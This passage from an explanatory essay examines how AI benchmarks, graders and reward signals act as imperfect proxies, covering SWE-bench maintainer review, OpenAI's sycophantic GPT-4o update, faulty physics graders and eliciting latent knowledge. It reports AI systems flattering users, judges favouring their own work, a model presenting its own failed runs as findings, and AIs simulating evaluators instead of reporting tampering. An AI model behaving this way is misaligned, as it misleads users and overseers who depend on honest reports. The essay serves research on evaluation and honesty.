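The adjustment used 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is therefore 34/68 = 50%. After the adjustment, the models' maintainer scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points lower without it. Because the sample was small, sampling error alone gives the 68% a range of about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

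Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Someone who only wants working software may not mind the second kind, so the size of the gap depends partly on what one takes the target to be. The conditions weren't entirely fair to the models, which had one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a developer to supply.

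Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI, in an article on flawed coding benchmarks, points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. But when the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. On this benchmark, overly lenient tests seem to have caused far more error than overly strict ones.

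People misread a score of 60% as meaning that a model could resolve 60% of real problems on its own, although what the benchmark measured was no secret. Halving every score wouldn't fix this, because the models failed in different ways. GPT-5, for instance, had considerably more patches rejected for poor code quality than Anthropic's models did. Anyone who wants to know how maintainers would rank two new models needs maintainers to review a sample of patches from each.

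The comparison also gives weak evidence that scores from maintainers were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year and could easily have been due to chance. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the gap may now be quite different.

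### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click is a proxy for the quality of the answer. It is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

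The update also changed memory and the freshness of the data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal, and two changes to training each add 0.6 points for flattery. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 points lower, so training discourages flattery. With both, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training begins to encourage flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this problem.

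The combined model looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured success partly by the same clicks, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model, so it shared much of the training signal's error.

The expert testers were a more independent check. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured it. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

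OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to block releases when proxy measurements or testers' impressions are bad, even if A/B tests look good.

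These measures improve the checks but don't by themselves make clicks a better reward. A better signal might be what users think of an answer some weeks after they act on it, although that would be slow and expensive to collect.

It is unclear how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the effect of the clicks, the company would have to retrain the same model without them.

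### Graders that reject correct answers

Companies and researchers who publish benchmark scores often rely on automatic graders, and few readers check individual verdicts. Ansari, Sun and colleagues became suspicious of models' low scores on physics benchmarks because physicists found the same models very capable in practice. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they had physicists review six benchmarks and decide whether each apparent error came from the model, the grader, or the question and its answer key.

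One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model's answer was P/(3√6) and the key's was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grader gave the model no credit. The grader scores an answer by how much its expression must change to become the key's, which is a proxy for whether the two have the same value.

Two of the six benchmarks, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, use fixed rules like this, and most of the apparent errors the physicists reviewed on both were grader errors. UGPhysics adds a judge model to its rules. Of the 22 apparent errors reviewed there, 3 came from the grader, 1 from the model being tested, and 18 from faulty questions or keys. The judge probably helped recognise equivalent expressions, but a judge that compares answers with a wrong key will reject correct ones.

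Bad grading can affect some models more than others. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%, but after the corrections both scored about 90%. The original 20-point difference was almost entirely an artefact of the grading, and it would have misled anyone using the scores to choose between the two models.

The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on 70 problems from CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Ansari and colleagues tested the model on 56 of them, using their own answer keys and a judge model. With the questions' original wording, it scored 83%. The other 14 problems may have been harder, but even if the model had failed them all, it would have scored 66% overall. Ansari and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gap to differences in grading. However, errors by their judge model could have raised or lowered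 the corrected scores.

Grading is harder when there is no short answer to compare against. A RAND report on grading with language models warns that existing methods are biased and often produce grades that differ from experts', particularly in specialised scientific fields. Experts also disagree with one another. A second set of maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that projects had already merged, so a judge model can't be expected to match every maintainer's verdict.

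Judge models may also favour their own work. The research organisation Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met this standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let the models judge the same outputs could have concluded that the models were ready to replace its staff.

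Better models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Self-preference can be hard to distinguish from good judgement, because a strong model's output may be the best available. Epoch could tell the difference because its staff had assessed the human work independently.

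Epoch's tasks also show that models with similar broad scores can differ in how well they do useful work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Astra scored 17 points lower on these tasks. The task score is the share of grading criteria that a model's work meets, which is different from whether Epoch would accept the work. In an earlier round, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading models averaged 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because a model could usually do it, so the average covers only tasks that the models still fail.

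GPT-6 Astra, one of the models, made a similar mistake in its own research. It ran an experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about what the other models could do.

### Wrong answer keys

Experts usually write the answer keys for difficult benchmarks, and everyone else treats them as the truth. Occasional mistakes in the keys hardly matter while models are weak, but matter much more once models are nearly always right.

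Suppose a fraction e of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model gets a fraction a of the questions right. If its mistakes are unrelated to the key's and no wrong answer happens to match the key, the fraction marked wrong is

(1 − a) + ae

The first term is the model's own errors, and the second is correct answers that the key marks wrong. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong. If the model is right half the time, only about 5% of the answers marked wrong are really correct. This rises to 17% if the model is right 80% of the time, and to 71% if it is right 98% of the time. A perfect model would score 95%.

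Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, faced this problem with 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. To avoid judge models, which add another source of error, the researchers changed questions that asked for formulas to ask for numbers. One question originally asked for a formula for the rate at which certain hypothetical particles turn into light inside a material. The final version specifies the properties of the material and the particles, and asks for the rate in two cases.

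This made the answers easy to compare with the key, but it couldn't guarantee that the key was right. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made several more errors than its final score of 49 out of 50 shows. The researchers took these back to the experts, who found and corrected subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answers to those questions all turned out to be right. The question it missed required an equation that would produce a given curve. No model solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the question's wording.

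After the final runs, an automated check found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted answers under any convention the models had chosen.

The audit by Ansari and colleagues suggests that such faults are also common in older benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results on five of the six benchmarks before and after the corrections. The last column is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

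| Benchmark | Questions kept | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 27 → 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 76 |
| HLE-Physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 |

The scores rose for different reasons. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model received credit for many more answers. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the number of correct answers fell slightly, but the score rose because the physicists removed 86 questions they considered faulty. On CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 questions and removed only one, which preserves more of the original test but takes more work.

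Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the choice of which ones to review favoured the model. On every benchmark in the table except CMT-Benchmark, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts wrong. Faulty questions that the model got credit for stayed in the test, and nobody looked for wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The corrected scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, though this can hardly explain a rise from 13% to 95%.

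TheoPhysEval may have the same bias. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody has a reason to look again. Shared mistakes are more likely when the expert used AI to work out the solution, as some contributors did. To estimate how often they occur, the researchers could have other experts solve a random sample of the problems, including some on which the model and the answer key agree.

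## Arguments about targets that nobody can observe

Some targets can't be checked the way panels can rate papers, maintainers can review patches, or physicists can rework a problem. A forecast about the year 2100 has a right answer, but it will arrive too late to train a model today. Nobody may understand an engineering plan well enough to verify an AI's claims about it. For philosophical work, it isn't even clear what would count as a measurement, since an explanation can satisfy its readers without clarifying anything.

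A developer can still train a model to predict people's opinions on such questions. The model is a trained approximation of opinion, and opinion is only a proxy for the truth. The other option is to train on questions that people can answer and hope that the model also answers the rest correctly.

### Truth and predicted opinion

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the difficulty with this second option in several posts. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, from 2021, he imagines training an AI to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The training answers cover only questions people can answer reliably. An AI that fits them may have learned either to answer honestly or to predict what people would say, and both give the same answers wherever people are right.

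*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering in its internal calculations. The developers therefore add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

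Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator converts the AI's information into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If people can tell what happened in every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and training does not favor either. If someone steals the diamond through invisible tampering, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator says that the diamond is safe.

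More careful labelling would not remove the difference. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* defines the answer of an ideal human, who makes no errors of reasoning, as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, s is the state of the world, O(s) is what a person would observe in that state, and ω is what the person actually observed. Suppose 99% of the situations that produce a certain video involve a safe diamond and 1% involve a theft with tampering. The ideal human who sees the video will always answer that the diamond is probably safe, and will be wrong in every theft.

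Systematic mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training labels are wrong because people always misjudge a certain camera angle. The translator matches 980 labels and the simulator can match all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Random mistakes would not favour the simulator, because neither reporter could predict them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, the outcome depends on the training method. A method that does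 not distinguish between AIs that do equally well in training may produce either an honest AI or one that simulates the evaluator.

The title claims more than this second theorem proves. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't give the probability of getting the simulator. Real training methods also find some solutions more easily than others, and the practical dispute is about whether they find the honest solution or the simulator more easily.

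### Which one would training find?

Christiano reports that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect sufficiently capable models to generalise in the intended way. The AI already has the information, so translating it into words may be simpler than modelling a person and their blind spots. His main worry is that an AI whose job involves predicting people already has a model of them and could reuse it to answer questions, whereas it might have to build the translation from scratch. Translation would be even harder if the AI describes the world in concepts that people don't have.

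One could try to make training favor honesty. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano proposed a learning process in which the complexity of honest answering would be offset by how much it narrowed down the possible models of people. He later wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. This is meant to favor the translator, because its answers depend on what happened off camera as well as on the video, while the simulator's depend only on the video. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers in ways unrelated to the truth.

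Developers might instead use feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues, whose theorems cover feedback that depends only on an AI's behaviour, suggest that this is worth trying.

### Does training on easy questions carry over?

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind. One method used a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material. Other methods used no true labels. The researchers knew the right answers to the harder questions but withheld them from every method.

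On one task, the probe did well with Llama 3.1 70B, ranking a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe, as would be typical in practice. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached only 67%.

Methods of both types did badly when the material had some feature that stood out more than truth. In one test, the researchers added to the prompt a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution, which presumably stood out less to the model, usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

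None of the methods recognised questions without a factual answer either. They scored political value judgements about as confidently as maths solutions. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because nobody has the labels that would reveal them. But they tested only prompts and probes, on models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first, so fine-tuned or newer models may do better.

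*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task at which the model was much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy. Training on correct labels did no better, and human annotators scored about 60%. The method therefore recovered something that imitating those annotators would have missed. It failed completely when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because the model did not already associate that with quality. If a philosopher's standard of clarity is similarly unlike anything the model uses, the method will produce labels that follow some other standard but still look coherent.

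*Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that factually correct labels can be the wrong ones for teaching honesty. It trained a model to say whether its previous answer was true, which made the model more honest in other situations. It then repeated the training using only hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. The gain in honesty mostly disappeared when the labels matched the facts, but much of it returned when they matched what the model apparently believed. The target of honesty training is thus the model's belief, which is also hard to observe. Labels from experts who know more than the model may teach it to say things it has no grounds to think true.

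Useful skills don't automatically carry over to open-ended work either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared two sources of reward for small language models, a program that checks answers and a reward model. Training on ordinary chat with the reward model improved maths almost as much as training on maths with the checker. But training with the checker soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whatever prompts the researchers used. However, judge models graded those answers, so the reward model's advantage on open-ended work may partly reflect preferences it shares with the judges.

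### Epistemic misalignment and the regress

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers how these difficulties could affect tools that help people work out what is true. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build strong versions of such tools quickly, but improving them still requires some signal of what counts as better. Short-run forecasts can be checked against what happens, whereas the only signal for conceptual research may be whether readers find the output helpful. A tool that learns from this signal could become persuasive without becoming more accurate. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) similarly argues that persuading someone is easier to measure than persuading them of something true.

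The lack of a good signal could be a bottleneck that stops people from building strong tools, but Forethought is more worried about methods that produce powerful tools aimed at something other than the truth, without anyone noticing. It calls this epistemic misalignment. In one of its examples, a society's tools give it wrong answers about consciousness, so it hands the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreats ones that are.

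Forethought doesn't estimate how likely this is. The closest experimental evidence is probably the policies that learned to deceive a gold judge, because their scores were excellent but reading their outputs showed that the scores were misleading.

Human judgement could supply the missing signal, but it becomes relatively more expensive as machines do more of the other work. Developers will be tempted to use AI judges, which someone must also train and check. If another AI does that, the same problem arises. Forethought asks how to ensure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink rather than compound over successive rounds.

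A simple model shows what this depends on. Let e be a judge's bias on a 100-point scale. Suppose each new judge inherits the previous judge's bias multiplied by a, and adds a new bias of b in the same direction:

next e = a × e + b

With a starting bias of 4 and b = 1, the bias falls towards 2 if a is 0.5. If a is 1.2, it reaches about 51 after ten rounds. The first judge is equally good in both cases, so checking it carefully would not show which outcome to expect. A developer would have to know how much of the bias each round passes on, and estimating that requires questions with known answers. The same AI might pass on more bias in philosophy than in arithmetic.

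Forethought admits it has no clear picture of the solution, but there are several proposals for getting a reliable signal without a person who knows the answer.

### Building tasks around known answers

A developer can create a task and decide the answer in advance. The label is then true by construction, like the location of an artificial nodule that a researcher has inserted into a lung scan. It is neither a proxy nor a trained approximation, because nobody estimated it. The uncertainty is instead about whether the artificial task resembles the real one.

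A technique called synthetic scalable oversight applies this to methods for supervising advanced AI. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Nobody can test debate directly on questions that are too hard for people, so the technique replaces the questions with random networks of abstract claims, in which each claim makes others more or less likely. The debaters are tiny neural networks that choose which claims to reveal to the judge. They don't need to understand language, so a developer can train them in minutes and make the network of claims as large as desired.

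Suppose a claim starts with even odds and three arguments bear on it. Argument A multiplies the odds by 8, B divides them by 2, and C divides them by 16. After hearing all three, the judge has odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. If the debate ends after A and B, the judge has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A good set of rules would give the debaters a reason to bring up C. Because the developer knows the whole network, they can score each set of rules by how close the judge comes to 20%.

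In this version, the "truth" is what the judge would conclude after hearing every possible argument, so the test will not detect a judge who weighs arguments badly. The technique also assumes that the random networks are realistic. Debate might work well if arguments form tight clusters and badly if they don't. Real records of arguments are a biased guide to their structure. Libraries of formal mathematics, for instance, leave out duplicate proofs and useless theorems.

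The developers of the technique have so far built artificial mathematics but no artificial debates. A search through about 4,000 ways of rewarding cooperating agents found one that beat the developers' own designs, but only in the artificial setting. The most useful next test would be to check whether different rules rank in the same order in artificial debates as in debates between real language models on questions with known answers.

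### Planting errors in good work

Another approach starts with work that is probably sound, such as a published proof. One model inserts a subtle mistake, and a second model learns to tell the damaged version from the original. This relies on mistakes being easier to insert than to find, so a weak model can create training data for a stronger one.

OpenAI's o4-mini learned in this way from proofs in which the weaker GPT-4.1 had planted errors. It then graded other models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, none of which had been in its training data. Its total scores differed from those of human experts by an average of 5.9 points out of 42, 46% less than before training. Three open models barely improved after similar training, and o4-mini was generally worse at grading solutions from stronger models.

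Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, had less success with the same idea. They planted errors in worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, and trained models to announce each mistake and correct it. On Sudoku, one model noticed 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural errors, which were made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, another model's rate fell from 83% to 20%.

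The planted errors were not obviously unrealistic. For the second model, 99% of a sample of natural errors also appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 planted ones. Planting the mistakes that the model makes naturally was therefore not enough. A likely explanation is that a planted error stands out because it interrupts a solution that the model would have continued correctly, whereas a natural error is a step that was likely under the model in that context.

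These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they were correcting their own reasoning partway through a problem. Grading another model's finished work may be easier. But the results show that testing a detector on planted errors can greatly overstate its value. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the kinds of mistakes that the developer planted and 10% of other kinds. If half of real mistakes are of the planted kinds, it catches only 50% of real mistakes, although its test score is 90%.

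The labels are also slightly less certain than they seem. The original may already contain a mistake, and a clumsy change may leave the argument valid. In philosophy, a researcher can plant a contradiction or remove a necessary premise, but can't deliberately plant a kind of mistake that nobody has recognised yet. A detector trained this way might be good at detecting violations of known standards of argument but useless for discovering that a whole field has gone wrong.

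### Self-play that rewards truth

In self-play, models improve by competing or cooperating with copies of themselves. This works for Go because the rules determine who has won. Forethought suggests looking for a similar loop for reasoning, where there is good reason to expect more computing power to produce more truthful answers. It thinks this is worth doing now because models may be able to learn a lot from the right loop before they can invent it.

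Debate is one candidate, but it rewards whoever convinces the judge, so it relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Peer prediction doesn't need a judge who can recognise the truth, because it scores an answer by how much it helps predict other participants' answers. Unlike an arbitrary lie, a correct answer helps predict what other competent models will say.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested this with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was told to deceive. The researchers first damaged a model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without any true labels. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost.

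The result shows that the game can restore knowledge a model already had, but not that it can lead to new truths. The result also depends on why the participants agree. If most of them share a misconception, repeating it may predict their answers better than stating the truth. Copies of one model are especially likely to share misconceptions.

### Consistency as a proxy

Some errors can be detected without knowing the answer. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance when only one can win, at least one forecast must be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten consistency rules into scores. These scores are proxies for accuracy because they are not fitted to outcomes.

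The score measures how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If p is the forecast that something will happen and q the forecast that it won't, the profit is

−2 log[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

This is zero when p + q = 1. It is 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and 0.045 for 98% and 12%. Both pairs add up to 110%, but the same 10-point excess gives a larger value when a forecast is close to certainty.

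Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with real forecasting accuracy on questions resolved in 2024, using eight language models with different prompts. Across forecasters, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules but was weak for others. It was among the strongest for the rule that the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P should equal the chance of both.

Some rules are probably uninformative because a forecaster can satisfy them without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the test on p and q but fails the conditional test, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Even passing every test would not prove accuracy, since a detailed and coherent story about the future can still be false.

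In another experiment, adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them consistent improved consistency on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and the forecasts became no more accurate. Consistency therefore seems more useful as a check held back from training than as a reward.

The correlation comes from a small set of 2024 models and questions that resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues hope that it also holds for better forecasters and longer horizons, and have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Another way to test long-range forecasts, suggested in Forethought's 2024 article, is to train a capable model only on old data and then ask it about events that have since happened. A model with no data after 1990 could forecast events in 2020, and its forecasts could be scored immediately against what happened. This would measure its skill at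 thirty-year forecasting, although that skill may not carry over to the next thirty years.

### Why should success carry over?

Sceptics ask why an AI that does well on constructed or easily checked tasks should be trusted on real tasks that nobody can check. The question applies to every proposal above. A detector of planted errors is a trained approximation of whether work contains a planted error, so on real work it may have a large label error that no constructed test can measure.

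One reply is that easy tasks only need to provide most of the AI's ability. Developers would then fine-tune it on hard questions with human supervision, to teach it how careful people revise their opinions, not which opinions they currently hold. Developers could test this by giving it new evidence and checking whether it updates as reasonable people would. If it does and has no hidden aims, letting it reason for a long time might produce conclusions about as good as people would reach with much more time. This replaces a target that nobody can observe with a process that people can partly observe. But people can only judge the steps they can follow, and a small bias in each step may compound over a long chain of reasoning, as in the regress.

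Others would rely less on generalisation. An AI might report simple facts honestly even if its philosophical judgements are unreliable, and people could use those facts to check its larger claims. For example, before deciding whether the diamond was safe, they could ask whether anyone had touched the camera. This works only for questions that break down into parts that people can judge.

Researchers can also measure how well honesty carries over to questions a model wasn't trained on, by pretending not to know some of the answers. They could train a language model to answer English speakers' questions about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences, then ask it about tone without having trained it to answer such questions. Bilingual speakers would check the answers. If the model can use tone to predict the next word of a French text but describes the tone wrongly when asked, it is failing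 to report information it has. Rewarding answers about tone for sounding plausible might help, or might only make the wrong ones more convincing.

A good result would still leave a gap between the questions tested and those that nobody has ever been able to answer. People have written a great deal about the tone of French sentences, so the model may have seen honest answers to such questions, but it can't have seen reliable answers to the unanswered ones. Testing several gaps of increasing difficulty would show whether honesty declines gradually or suddenly, though applying the results to questions that no human can check would remain an extrapolation.
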